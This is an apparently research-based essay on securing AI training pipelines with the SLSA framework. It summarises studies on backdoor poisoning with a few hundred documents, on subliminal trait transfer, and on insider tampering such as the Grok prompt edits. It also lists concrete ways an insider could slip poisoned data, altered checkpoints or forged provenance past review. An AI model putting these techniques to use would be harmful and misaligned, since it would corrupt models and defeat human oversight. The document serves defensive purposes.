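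System prompts are easy to read, but also easy to change in production because no training run is needed. The prompt isn't part of the weights, so a verifier that checks only the serving file will accept the model with any prompt. The laboratory would need to keep the prompt in a protected branch and have the serving machines check it as well.

SLSA suggests that the review system verify and display a binary file's provenance. For weights, this is more useful than comparing contents. If an engineer changed the starting checkpoint for post-training, the reviewer would see which run produced the new checkpoint and from which code and data. The reviewer would be approving the checkpoint's origin without having examined the checkpoint itself. For a model downloaded without provenance, the reviewer would have only the publisher's name and any available test results.

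### How few poisoned documents are enough

Reviewers cannot read all of a pretraining dataset, but this would matter less if an attacker had to corrupt a large share of it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means a very large number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

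The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. Three runs of each combination made 72 models in total. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to the trigger. Here, that behaviour was producing gibberish.

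The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. An attack counted as successful if it increased perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Reviewing a random sample is therefore unlikely to catch the poisoned documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the other documents were the same length, the largest model's dataset would contain about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have roughly a 1 in 600 chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about 430,000 for an even chance. A reviewer who saw one would probably notice the gibberish, and a simple program could search for it, but an insider would presumably choose something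 less conspicuous.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on smaller, more specific datasets. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so ordinary evaluations could miss the backdoor. But human review is most practical in fine-tuning, because a person reading the poisoned examples would see harmful questions with compliant answers.

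It is unclear how much of the pretraining result carries over to a finished product. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They also tested only simple behaviours. Still, they assumed an outside attacker who could alter part of the training data. An employee who assembles the dataset already has that access and could add 250 files in minutes.

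### Traits that readers cannot find

Sometimes reading every record would not help either. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for instance, and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format, and train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, yet it often names owls when asked for its favourite animal.

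The effect can be large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which students of a teacher model that favored cats chose "cat" in 91.1% of responses, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it was weak when the add-on was very small or very large. But they used the same learning rate for every size of add-on. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern, then tuned the learning rate for each size and found that the smallest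 add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. With about 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the trait strongly, so the effect doesn't seem to be just an artifact of LoRA.

Nief and colleagues also found that a trained trait can weaken when the system prompt changes. That finding still stands, because the later experiments used the same default system prompt in training and testing. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves named a wolf in 50.4% of responses under the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Testers who use a different system prompt from the one in production could therefore miss a trait that customers will encounter.

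A reviewer therefore cannot judge a dataset's safety from the data alone, because the same sequences can have almost no effect in one training configuration and a strong effect in another. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of synthetic data should consider how developers will use it. SLSA's rule about contexts lets each project define what counts as a context, so the laboratory could approve a dataset only for a particular training configuration and require another review before anyone used the data elsewhere.

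Two related techniques come closer to real post-training data. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers. Researchers then remove answers that refer to the favoured subject, using fixed rules and a second model told what to look for. The student still acquires the preference, although follow-up work found subtle traces in the text that people and models could often identify. Logit-linear selection needs no newly generated text. It takes an existing collection of paired answers, one chosen and one rejected, and scores each pair by how much a biased instruction would increase a model's preference for the chosen answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs transfers the bias. A reviewer could check every pair and find each one genuine and harmless, because the engineer manipulates the data only by choosing which pairs to keep.

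Most of this research concerns trivial preferences, such as a favourite animal or country, and Feng and colleagues describe the transfer of more complex behaviours as an open question. The number experiments also work best when teacher and student share a base model. AI companies often meet that condition because they use their own models to produce data for the next version. It is too early to assume that an insider could transmit something like a hidden loyalty this way, but reviewers can't reliably rule it out by reading the data.

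### Reviewing how the data was made

For data that a model or program produced, two people can review the code that produced it. In the owl experiment, the numbers look harmless, but a reviewer of the generating code would immediately see that the teacher model's instruction mentions owls. The review should also cover the filters and the code that chooses which records to keep, since selection alone can introduce a bias.

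This only works if the reviewed code produced the data. An engineer could submit a clean script for review and upload numbers from a different teacher. The laboratory therefore has to treat data generation as a build, with provenance that connects the finished dataset to the reviewed commit. It also has to know where the teacher came from, because someone could train a preference into the teacher's weights beforehand and leave its instructions blank, and the script would still look clean.

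When data comes from outside the company, a reviewer can examine the list of sources and might notice that an engineer had added an obscure website or that a supplier of demonstrations was new. The list is weaker evidence about the documents themselves, because an approved source may contain material from anyone. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. An employee who knew when the company collected its data could edit public pages shortly beforehand without leaving anything unusual in the company's own records.

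SLSA does not spell out these substitutes. Its advice to render images and display provenance comes closest, and an assessor might reasonably disagree with a company that claimed Source L4 for datasets on this basis. Such a company should state which datasets two people read in full and which they checked only by reviewing the code or the sources. Two people should read demonstrations, rubrics and other small human-written datasets in full, since this is feasible and there is no generating code to inspect.

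### When a model writes the code

L4 allows an exception for a "trusted robot", which SLSA defines as automation that the organization authorizes to act in explicitly defined contexts. An organization may permanently exempt such a robot from a policy, so it can merge a change that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories.

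SLSA's threat list, however, treats exempting robots from review as a weakness. It describes an adversary who takes over a robot account that can submit changes without review, and the solution is to require two people for those changes, "ignoring the robot". A company can therefore meet the wording of L4 and still have this weakness. Anyone relying on the company's claim should ask which robots it has exempted.

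Coding models make this exception much more important, and they fit the definition of a trusted robot poorly. The definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A program that copies files can meet this condition, but a coding model writes what an engineer asks for. A request doesn't strictly change the model's codebase, but it lets one engineer determine what the model submits, which the condition seems meant to prevent. The laboratory shouldn't let a coding model merge its own changes to training code under this exception.

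A review record can also show two accounts when only one person agreed to the change. This happens when an engineer asks a model for a change, the model uploads it from its own account, and the engineer approves it. SLSA warns about people who control several accounts, including robot accounts, and recommends either barring robots from writing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviewers. Since a trusted person must be human, a model's approval never counts toward the two people required, although a company may still use a model to look for mistakes.

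If an engineer uploads code that a model wrote under the engineer's own name, one other reviewer is enough to satisfy the two-person rule. The rule makes sense when authors know what they wrote, but the engineer may have only skimmed the generated code, in which case at most one person has read it properly.

The volume of changes could be an even bigger problem. Suppose the laboratory's forty engineers used to submit 200 changes a week and now submit 1,000 with a model's help. Each engineer would have to review 25 changes a week instead of five, or 50 if the laboratory required two human reviewers besides the model. Some engineers would start approving changes without reading them.

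SLSA's questions for assessors suggest that a trusted robot could have Build L3 provenance and come from source that meets L4. If the robot is a conventional program, this is good evidence that it does what its reviewed code specifies. If it is a model, the provenance and source level show how the company trained it, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will write.

### What two reviewers may still let through

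Version 1.2 lists three ways to defeat review from within and describes all of them as "not currently addressed by SLSA". Two trusted people can collude. An author can write a change that looks benign to trick an honest reviewer, a tactic sometimes called a "bugdoor". A reviewer can also approve a change without reading it. An earlier version of the list, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, placed all three outside the specification's scope, so the newer wording leaves room for future requirements.

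To counter collusion, SLSA suggests that a producer add more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. Extra approvals slow down honest work, and they add little if the reviewers report to the same manager. A less burdensome improvement would be to stop authors from choosing their reviewers. If the laboratory assigned reviewers at random, an engineer with one accomplice among the other 39 would have a 1 in 39 chance of getting the accomplice as a reviewer. The engineer could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the change until the accomplice was assigned, so the system should keep the same reviewer for a resubmitted change and flag repeated withdrawals.

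Random assignment makes deception easier, however, because the reviewer may not know the code. For example, a small error in one of a data filter's conditions might let through documents with one particular phrase. An expert on the filter might question the condition, while an engineer from another team would probably assume it had a purpose. The laboratory could ask for one expert and one randomly chosen reviewer on the parts of the pipeline where a hidden change would do the most damage.

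Approval without reading is the hardest to detect from records, because the attestation looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the change. The laboratory could look for large changes approved within seconds, or occasionally submit harmless test changes with a planted fault. Such checks would catch careless reviewers more often than corrupt ones, because corrupt reviewers can easily delay their approval.

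### The changes to Grok's prompt

Review can also fail because someone bypasses it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two such public incidents with the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

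In May 2025, Grok began bringing up controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated and reversed what it called an unauthorized modification. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and acknowledged that its existing code review process "was circumvented in this incident". It did not disclose who made the change or how.

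Whether SLSA could have stopped the change depends on the missing details. If an ordinary employee edited the production prompt directly, a protected branch with enforced two-party review, combined with a check on the serving machines, should have stopped it. But the person may have had enough privileges to switch off the review or the check, and no SLSA level covers that case. The only evidence outsiders have that the change was unauthorized is xAI's own statement.

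xAI promised additional checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt and, as Newsday reports, began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review changes. Public scrutiny had worked in February, when users could see the offending line for themselves. But a copy on GitHub can differ from the prompt in production. An employee who bypassed the repository again would leave the public version unchanged, and readers of that version would see nothing wrong.

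## Running training as a hosted, isolated and hermetic build

Two-party review protects a model only if the training run uses the code, data and settings that the reviewers approved. Three build properties are relevant here. A hosted build, which SLSA requires from Build L2, runs on a build platform rather than an individual's workstation. An isolated build, which Build L3 requires, runs in a fresh environment, free of outside influence except what the build itself requests. A hermetic build, which version 1.2 no longer requires, has no network access and can read only inputs declared in advance. The specification includes a warning not to confuse isolated builds with hermetic ones.

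Suppose an engineer at the fictional laboratory wants to add a poisoned dataset to the pretraining run. Because the build is hosted, the engineer can't train the model on a private machine and write the record by hand. Because it is isolated, the engineer can't use a second job on the same cluster to alter the official job's memory. But if the official job loads every file in a certain storage folder, the engineer can put the poisoned file there. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the official job loads the file itself, but a hermetic build couldn't read it.

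### Work that escapes the platform

Large pretraining runs are too big for a workstation, so the hosted requirement matters mainly for smaller jobs. Build L2 rules out converting a checkpoint on an engineer's laptop, or fine-tuning a model on a machine under a desk, and then uploading the result.

Interactive sessions are a less obvious problem. Suppose an engineer reserves a machine in the cluster, logs in, installs libraries by hand and starts a fine-tuning job from the command line. The run may count as hosted because the machine belongs to the platform, but the control plane records little beyond the reservation. The laboratory should treat checkpoints from such sessions as experiments and never release them.

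Part of a hosted run can also take place on a laptop, where a launch script may read the reviewed configuration file, fill in some values and send the expanded version to the cluster. The cluster can't verify that this version still matches the original. SLSA recommends that the platform read the configuration directly from version control. Otherwise, the company has to secure the expansion as a separate build, which can be difficult on an untrusted workstation, according to SLSA.

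### How often large runs stop

SLSA models a build as a single execution, but a large training run rarely finishes in one. The accelerators work in step, so one faulty chip can stop the whole job, and engineers also stop runs on purpose.

Meta trained its language model OPT-175B on 992 accelerators. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months and estimates that there were at least 70 automatic ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Hardware problems caused most of the 419 unexpected interruptions, and the other 47 were planned. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a job on 1,000 accelerators that went through 28 separate runs in 10 days. *AutoRL* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that runs reinforcement learning,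 reports 11 failures in 352.5 hours of training a coding agent.

| Training run | Published count | Same rate over 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | At least 35 manual and an estimated 70 automatic restarts in two months | About 105 restarts |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 466 interruptions in 54 days | About 518 interruptions |
| ByteDance job on 1,000 accelerators | 28 runs in 10 days | 168 runs |
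| Coding agent in *AutoRL* | 11 failures in 352.5 hours | About 45 failures |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the definition of an interruption differed. The rate can also vary a lot within one run. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's records for OPT-175B show more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period. Smaller clusters have the same problem less often. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a model trained with 480 accelerators, reports hardware issues almost every week.

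Insider risk depends more on who restarts a training run than on how often it stops. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, says that someone had to submit a new job by hand after every error, although the cluster's scheduler could chain jobs to reduce this work. Each manual submission gives an insider a chance to change the command. Llama 3 needed significant manual intervention only three times in a 54-day period of training, because automation handled the other interruptions. Meta presumably built that automation to save time, but it also removed hundreds of opportunities to tamper with the run.

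Automation will not remove the deliberate restarts. Over three months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data, or 17.3% of all incidents. They compare training a large model to a scientific experiment, which suggests that staff will keep adjusting runs however reliable the hardware becomes.

### Isolation when each job inherits from the last

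Build L3 requires that no build can persist in, or influence, the environment of a later one. Training jobs can still pass state through checkpoints under this rule if the later job names the exact checkpoint as an input. A job that instead resumes from whichever file is newest in a folder is open to tampering. Anyone who can write to that folder could save an altered checkpoint under a higher step number, and the automatic restart after the next hardware failure would load it. Besides the weights, the attacker could alter the optimizer's internal state and the run's position in the data, which a checkpoint may also include. Some file formats can also contain code that runs on loading.

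Fast recovery also conflicts with the requirement for fresh environments. ByteDance's system can replace the training code while leaving the rest of the running environment in place, and it keeps backup checkpoints on other machines in the same job so that a restart needn't fetch them from remote storage. If the laboratory counts the restarted job as a new build, that build inherits whatever the old job left on those machines, which Build L3 does not allow. If it counts both jobs as one build, the provenance has to record that the code changed partway through. The system also prepares standby machines in advance and runs self-checks on them before they join a job. These machines fit the rule better because they can be fresh as long as no other build has used them.

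A training job may use a cached copy of its dataset that an earlier job split into tokens. An insider could alter this copy without changing the original dataset or its digest. Build L3 requires a build's output to be the same whether or not it uses the cache. To achieve this, SLSA's early draft specified that a build should find cached files by the digest of their contents, so an altered file would no longer match.

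SLSA also suggests asking how long a compromised build environment could stay active on the platform. A software build often takes minutes, but a training job could run for days before anything forces a restart, and an intruder would have access the whole time.

### Recording changes made by hand

The OPT-175B team lowered the learning rate several times during training and cut the threshold for gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, from 1.0 to 0.3. They also switched to a different optimizer and back, and moved to a newer version of their training library. During Llama 3's pretraining, Meta increased the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages and reduced the share of data it had come to regard as low quality. These were all ordinary engineering decisions, so an insider who added a dataset midway would be making a fairly normal-looking change.

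Engineers can also change a run without stopping it. *AutoRL* distinguishes cold changes, which are made by resuming the run from a checkpoint, from hot changes, which take effect while the job is running. It lists six hot changes to one reinforcement learning run, including changes to the grader that scored the model's answers during training. The grader used for evaluation stayed the same.

Build L3 requires the provenance to record each hot change as an external parameter. A useful entry would give the training step, the old and new values, who made the change and who approved it. *Interactive Training* (2025) shows that such logging is feasible. It describes a system that lets people or AI agents adjust a run in progress and logs every intervention so that someone can replay the run. To meet Build L3, however, the entries must come from the control plane or pass its checks, because an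 engineer who controls the training job could alter a log that the job writes itself.

SLSA advises verifiers to reject parameters they don't recognize, so an engineer who lowers the learning rate overnight to save a failing run could make the resulting model impossible to release, even if the change is recorded. SLSA does let a verifier accept a range of values if every value in the range is safe. The laboratory could approve in advance any cut in the learning rate of up to 60%, which would have covered a repair in *AutoRL* that lowered it from 5 to 2 millionths. This carries some risk, since the learning rate affected how strongly hidden traits passed between models in the subliminal learning experiments. Changes to the data, the grader or the code should always need a reviewed commit.

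SLSA allows a platform, after careful analysis, to leave out of the provenance any parameters that don't affect the build's behaviour, such as its priority. Meta's engineers turned on extra diagnostic tracing for Llama 3 by changing the configuration without restarting the training job. The laboratory could leave similar changes out of the provenance, but only if nobody can use the same channel to alter the training itself.

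### Inputs that nobody declared

Even if the laboratory records every intervention, the run can read data that isn't listed in its provenance, because SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies. For training, this is the most important gap in Build L3. The control plane must generate or verify each entry, so the entries should be accurate, but some dependencies may be missing.

If an engineer put a poisoned file in the storage folder, for example, the provenance would still show the approved commit, configuration and builder, and the verifier would accept the model. The platform would also meet the isolation requirement, which allows a build to fetch anything it requests and to call services outside the platform.

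Making each dataset's digest an external parameter shows what the run was supposed to use, but not that it used nothing else. Ruling out other inputs takes both pinning and hermetic execution. Pinning replaces every reference that can change, such as a folder or the word "latest", with a digest. Hermetic execution makes the pinned inputs the only ones the job can reach. In SLSA's early draft, the control plane fetched every artifact, checked it and blocked network access while the build steps ran. The provenance had to list every dependency available to the build, used or not. The control plane can compile that list from what it supplied, without observing what the job read.

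Large training runs can't follow these rules literally. Their accelerators constantly exchange data over a network, and the dataset may be too big to copy to the machines beforehand. But SLSA treats all the machines in a distributed build as one environment, so the laboratory could allow traffic among them and block everything else. To supply the data, the control plane could run a read-only gateway that serves only the declared files and checks each one against its digest. SLSA doesn't describe such a gateway, so an assessor would have to judge whether it achieves the same result.

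The draft's network rule is also too weak to stop a capable insider. It was meant to deter "a reasonable team" from fetching undeclared inputs and did not have to stop "a determined adversary", so blocking access with a container was enough to meet it. An engineer might escape the container, so the laboratory should block the traffic with equipment that is outside the training machines and that engineers can't configure. The people who administer that equipment could still let the traffic through.

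A hermetic run will train on poisoned data if someone declares that data as an input. But the insider must then include the data in a reviewed list, with a digest that investigators can later match to a file.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to make hermetic because the run produces much of its own training data. The model attempts tasks, perhaps running code or searching the web, and learns from the scores its attempts receive. If the grader is a model on a separate service, whoever operates that service can influence what the trained model learns without touching the training code. For example, an insider could slightly raise the scores of answers that favour a particular company. Build L3 allows calls to such a service, and the list of dependencies may omit the service.

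The tasks can change too. In *AutoRL*, the coding agent started with more than 700 tasks, but had 656 in its second pass and 453 in its third. Dropping tasks may have been reasonable, but a list fixed at the start would have been out of date by the second pass.

The laboratory can bring much of this inside the build environment. It can run the grader and the machines that execute the model's code there, pin the grader's weights, and replace the live web with a stored copy. Changing the grader or the tasks would then require a new build that starts from the last checkpoint.

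If the model has to train on the live web, the run can't be hermetic. The laboratory could still send all traffic through a proxy that logs every request and response, and put the log's digest in the provenance field SLSA reserves for byproducts. After a suspected attack, an investigator could then use the log to find out what the model had seen. But the verifier wouldn't catch a malicious response before release unless someone also searched the log.

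### A 60-day run in segments

Assume that the laboratory pretrains its model for 60 days on 1,000 accelerators, and that the run stops as often as the ByteDance job. It then consists of 168 uninterrupted stretches with 167 restarts between them. The laboratory treats each stretch, or segment, as a separate build with the following external parameters:

- the digest of the checkpoint from which the segment starts, except in the first segment, which has none;
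- the digest of the data manifest, a file that lists every data file by its own digest and gives the mixing proportions;
- the configuration revision, a reviewed commit that also determines the training code and the container image;
- any intervention while the segment is running.

SLSA normally puts artifact digests in the list of dependencies and reserves external parameters for values that someone passes to the platform. The laboratory therefore requires whoever starts a segment, whether a person or the restart software, to pass the digests themselves. This makes the digests external parameters, which Build L3 requires to be complete.

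At the start of a segment, the control plane checks the checkpoint and the manifest against their digests and creates a fresh environment. During the segment, it records the digest of every checkpoint that the job writes to permanent storage. When the segment ends, the control plane issues provenance for those checkpoints, and the next segment may start only from a checkpoint that has provenance. The control plane must issue provenance even after a crash, because otherwise an insider who could crash the job could create a gap in the records.

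The run produces 168 provenance records. If manual changes cause 17.3% of restarts, matching their share of incidents at ByteDance, staff cause 29 restarts deliberately and failures cause the other 138. After a failure, only the starting checkpoint changes, so software can approve the restart. Each deliberate change needs a second person's approval, which means about one review every two days. At Llama 3's rate of interruption, the run would produce about 519 records, but only about 52 of the interruptions would be planned, and some of those would be automated maintenance. The number of reviews therefore grows much more slowly than the number of records.

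The laboratory could reduce the number of records from 168 to 30 by treating a restart after a failure as part of the same build. The control plane would still have to verify the checkpoint before loading it, since someone could have altered the file in storage. After that check, issuing another record takes very little extra work, so all 168 seem worth keeping.

Staff will sometimes restart training from an earlier checkpoint, as the OPT-175B team did when training became unstable. The records then branch, and the segments originally run after that checkpoint no longer contribute to the final model. The laboratory should still keep the records of those segments, because otherwise an insider could discard part of the training without leaving evidence.

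Before release, the verifier has to follow the records from the final checkpoint back to the first segment and reject the model if any record is missing. SLSA makes this kind of recursive check optional, so the laboratory must require it in its own rules.

This design would not have met level 4, the top level of version 0.1, which required the list of user parameters to be empty so that the build script alone defined the build. To comply, the laboratory would have to commit each new starting checkpoint's digest to the repository, with two people's approval, before every restart, including the 138 restarts after failures, many of them at night. A company that wants hermetic training should therefore combine the old rules on inputs with version 1.2's rules on parameters, rather than copy all of the old level 4.

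### What the segments cost

The records take up little space, and a program can check 168 signatures quickly. The main costs are idle accelerators and repeated work.

Checking the checkpoints takes little time. If each checkpoint is 5 terabytes and 125 machines share the work, each computing digests at one gigabyte per second, a check takes 40 seconds. At that rate, 167 checks take less than two hours of a 1,440-hour run.

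The laboratory would lose more time by giving up the faster ways to recover from failures. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every training step, which is too often to compute a digest each time. If the laboratory restarts only from checkpoints in permanent storage and saves one every 30 minutes, each failure wastes 15 minutes of training on average, or about 35 hours over 138 failures. If creating a fresh environment adds 10 minutes to each restart, the run loses another 28 hours.

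Review could also leave the accelerators idle for 29 hours if each of the 29 deliberate changes waited an hour, but most of this delay is avoidable. Wan and colleagues describe holding a code change until a failure interrupts the run anyway. With 138 failures in 60 days, the next one is usually less than half a day away, and the reviewer can read the change in the meantime. Only urgent repairs would then leave the accelerators idle, and reviewers could avoid some of those delays by approving small cuts in the learning rate in advance.

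These delays total about 93 hours, or 6.5% of the run. Many developers already accept some of the repeated work because they save checkpoints every half hour or so. The measures that add the least time also give the most protection against the attacks described above. A pinned manifest and a gateway keep out undeclared data, and checking digests stops someone from swapping a checkpoint between segments. A laboratory that finds 6.5% too long a delay should adopt these first and relax the rule on fresh environments, although it couldn't then claim Build L3 for the run.

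### Which stages to make hermetic first

Format conversion is the best place to start. It takes one checkpoint and one program as inputs, needs no network access and finishes quickly. Some methods of lowering numerical precision also need a small sample of text, which the laboratory can declare as another input. Conversion happens after evaluation, so weights altered during conversion would reach customers untested.

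Packaging the weights with the other files the serving machines need is just as simple, and so is averaging several checkpoints into one. Meta made the final pretrained Llama 3 model this way, and in post-training it averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. If an averaging job can read undeclared files, an insider could blend in a model that nobody reviewed.

Short fine-tuning runs come next, if their datasets are fixed. A run that takes a few hours can restart after a failure, so it doesn't need to be split into segments, and staff have little reason to intervene. Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, each with one stage of training on example answers and another on preferences between answers. That is at least 12 separate runs, so a company could try hermetic execution on one of them without delaying the whole project.

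Pretraining should wait until the data gateway works reliably at full speed, and reinforcement learning will probably come last. This order is based on each stage's length and number of inputs, not on published trials, so a company's own tools may make a different order easier.

The laboratory can enforce the rule one stage at a time. If a build platform has modes with different levels of security, SLSA requires each mode to have its own builder identity. The laboratory can therefore run hermetic jobs under a separate identity and have the verifier reject any serving file that was converted under a different one. Pretraining can continue as before.

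## Signing provenance and checking it before deployment

The laboratory's pretraining run produces 168 provenance records, and post-training and format conversion add more. The records protect the model only if insiders can't forge them and a verifier checks them before the weights go into use.

### What "unforgeable" means

Build L2 requires authentic provenance, meaning that a verifier can confirm, normally through a digital signature, which platform issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. Build L3 also requires the provenance to be unforgeable, which SLSA defines as "strongly resistant to forgery by tenants".

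Under L3, the signing key must be in a secure management system that only the build service's account can use, and the environment that runs the tenant's code must have no access to the key. The control plane must also generate or verify the fields of the record, so an engineer can't write the list of dependencies. At L2, a tenant may supply some fields, including that list, so an engineer's training script could leave out a dataset and still get a signed record.

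The one exception at L3 is the digest of the output file, which the tenant's build may report without any check. SLSA treats this as harmless because a build can legitimately produce any file by copying it from input to output. If an engineer runs an unapproved script and falsely claims that it produced the approved checkpoint, the record still shows the unapproved script. But a record showing an approved program is not enough. The laboratory's conversion program will turn an altered checkpoint into an altered serving file with a valid record, so the verifier must also check which checkpoint went in.

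None of these rules restricts the six administrators, who can change the program that fills in the fields or use the signing key directly.

### A record for the tuned checkpoint

SLSA's recommended format builds on in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about steps in a supply chain. A signed envelope contains a statement that identifies the artifact and describes the build. The example below is a statement for the laboratory's tuned checkpoint, with invented values and shortened digests. It omits the signature and two fixed strings that identify the format.

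```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "tuned-checkpoint", "digest": {"sha256": "7c1e..."}}],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:lab:post-training:v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "training-code",
        "configRevision": "5e20...",
        "startingCheckpoint": "sha256:a94f...",
        "dataManifest": "sha256:03bd...",
        "interventions": []
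      },
      "internalParameters": {"nodeSetup": "setup-script-31"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "container-image", "digest": {"sha256": "e6c8..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "urn:lab:cluster:training"},
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "run-0417"}
    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` is the checkpoint. A large checkpoint usually consists of many files, so one digest has to represent all of them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends listing each file's hash in a manifest. A root hash computed from the manifest then identifies the whole model in other documents, including SLSA provenance.

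The `buildType` identifies the kind of job and determines how the verifier interprets the parameters. The verifier must check all the `externalParameters`, because SLSA treats them as untrusted. The empty `interventions` list means nobody changed the run by hand.

The `internalParameters` are optional and mainly help with debugging and investigating incidents. Verifiers need not check them because they trust the platform. Here, `nodeSetup` identifies a script that the administrators run on every machine before training starts. An administrator could add a step to the script that alters the training data as the machines read it, and a verifier that followed the specification would accept the checkpoint. The laboratory could also require the script to come from a reviewed commit, which would catch an administrator who changed the script unless they also falsified the record.

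The remaining fields give a possibly incomplete list of known dependencies and identify the platform and the run. `builder.id` represents the whole build platform, including its administrators, and is meant to be the only field that determines the SLSA Build level. `invocationId` helps investigators find the logs for the run.

### The order of the checks

A verifier that receives a file and its provenance goes through four steps.

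1. Signature. It checks the signature against the public keys in its root of trust. Until this succeeds, anyone could have written the other fields.
2. Digest. It computes the file's digest and compares it with the `subject`. A genuine record for a different file fails here.
3. Builder identity. It looks up the signing key and the `builder.id` together and finds the highest level at which it trusts that pair. SLSA's detailed procedure treats an unlisted builder as Build L1 instead of rejecting it, so the laboratory should also require at least L3.
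4. Expectations. It compares the repository, the build type and the external parameters with the approved values, and rejects any parameter it doesn't recognize.

The laboratory has to repeat these steps for each link in the chain, from the serving file back to the first segment of the pretraining run.

The digests of the data and the starting checkpoint differ from run to run, so the expectations can't list them in advance. If someone had to edit the expectations before every release, edits would become routine and a malicious one would be easier to miss. The laboratory can instead set a rule that the digests of the data manifest and the base checkpoint must appear in the reviewed configuration. A second rule can require that, after a restart, the starting checkpoint has valid provenance from the same run. The expectations then need editing only when the training process changes.

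### Three attempts to deploy the wrong weights

| Attempt | Signature | Digest | Builder | Expectations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer replaces the serving file after evaluation and keeps the old record | Valid | Doesn't match | Not reached | Not reached | Rejected |
| An engineer runs the official job on an unapproved branch | Valid | Matches | Approved | Not met, if they require a commit from the main branch | Rejected if the expectations are strict |
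| An administrator gets the control plane to sign a false record | Valid | Matches | Approved | Met | Accepted |

The engineer who swaps the weights could also supply a record from their own training run, which would match the new file but show an unapproved process. Or the engineer could swap the tuned checkpoint before conversion. The conversion record would then be genuine, with the altered checkpoint as its input, and the verifier would reject the converted file only if it also checked the checkpoint's own record.

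The engineer might have more success using an old checkpoint, which would not require altering or forging anything. SLSA ties expectations to a package name, not to a particular file, so any checkpoint that the official pipeline has produced under that name may pass, including one from before the last round of safety training.

If the expectations specify only the repository, a commit on an unapproved experimental branch in that repository passes verification. SLSA also lets the verifier ignore a list of external parameters. An engineer can set these to any value, so the list should contain only parameters that can't affect the model.

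The false record passes because the administrator can write it to match the verifier's expectations. For example, the record could pair the digest of a checkpoint trained on an extra dataset with the reviewed configuration and data manifest. Stricter expectations wouldn't help, because the administrator can find out what they are.

### Linking test results to the weights

A checkpoint that fails every safety test can still have valid provenance. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that a signed SLSA attestation may establish how an artifact was built but does not automatically prove that the system is safe or that someone with authority approved it. CoSAI similarly distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties, such as a test score.

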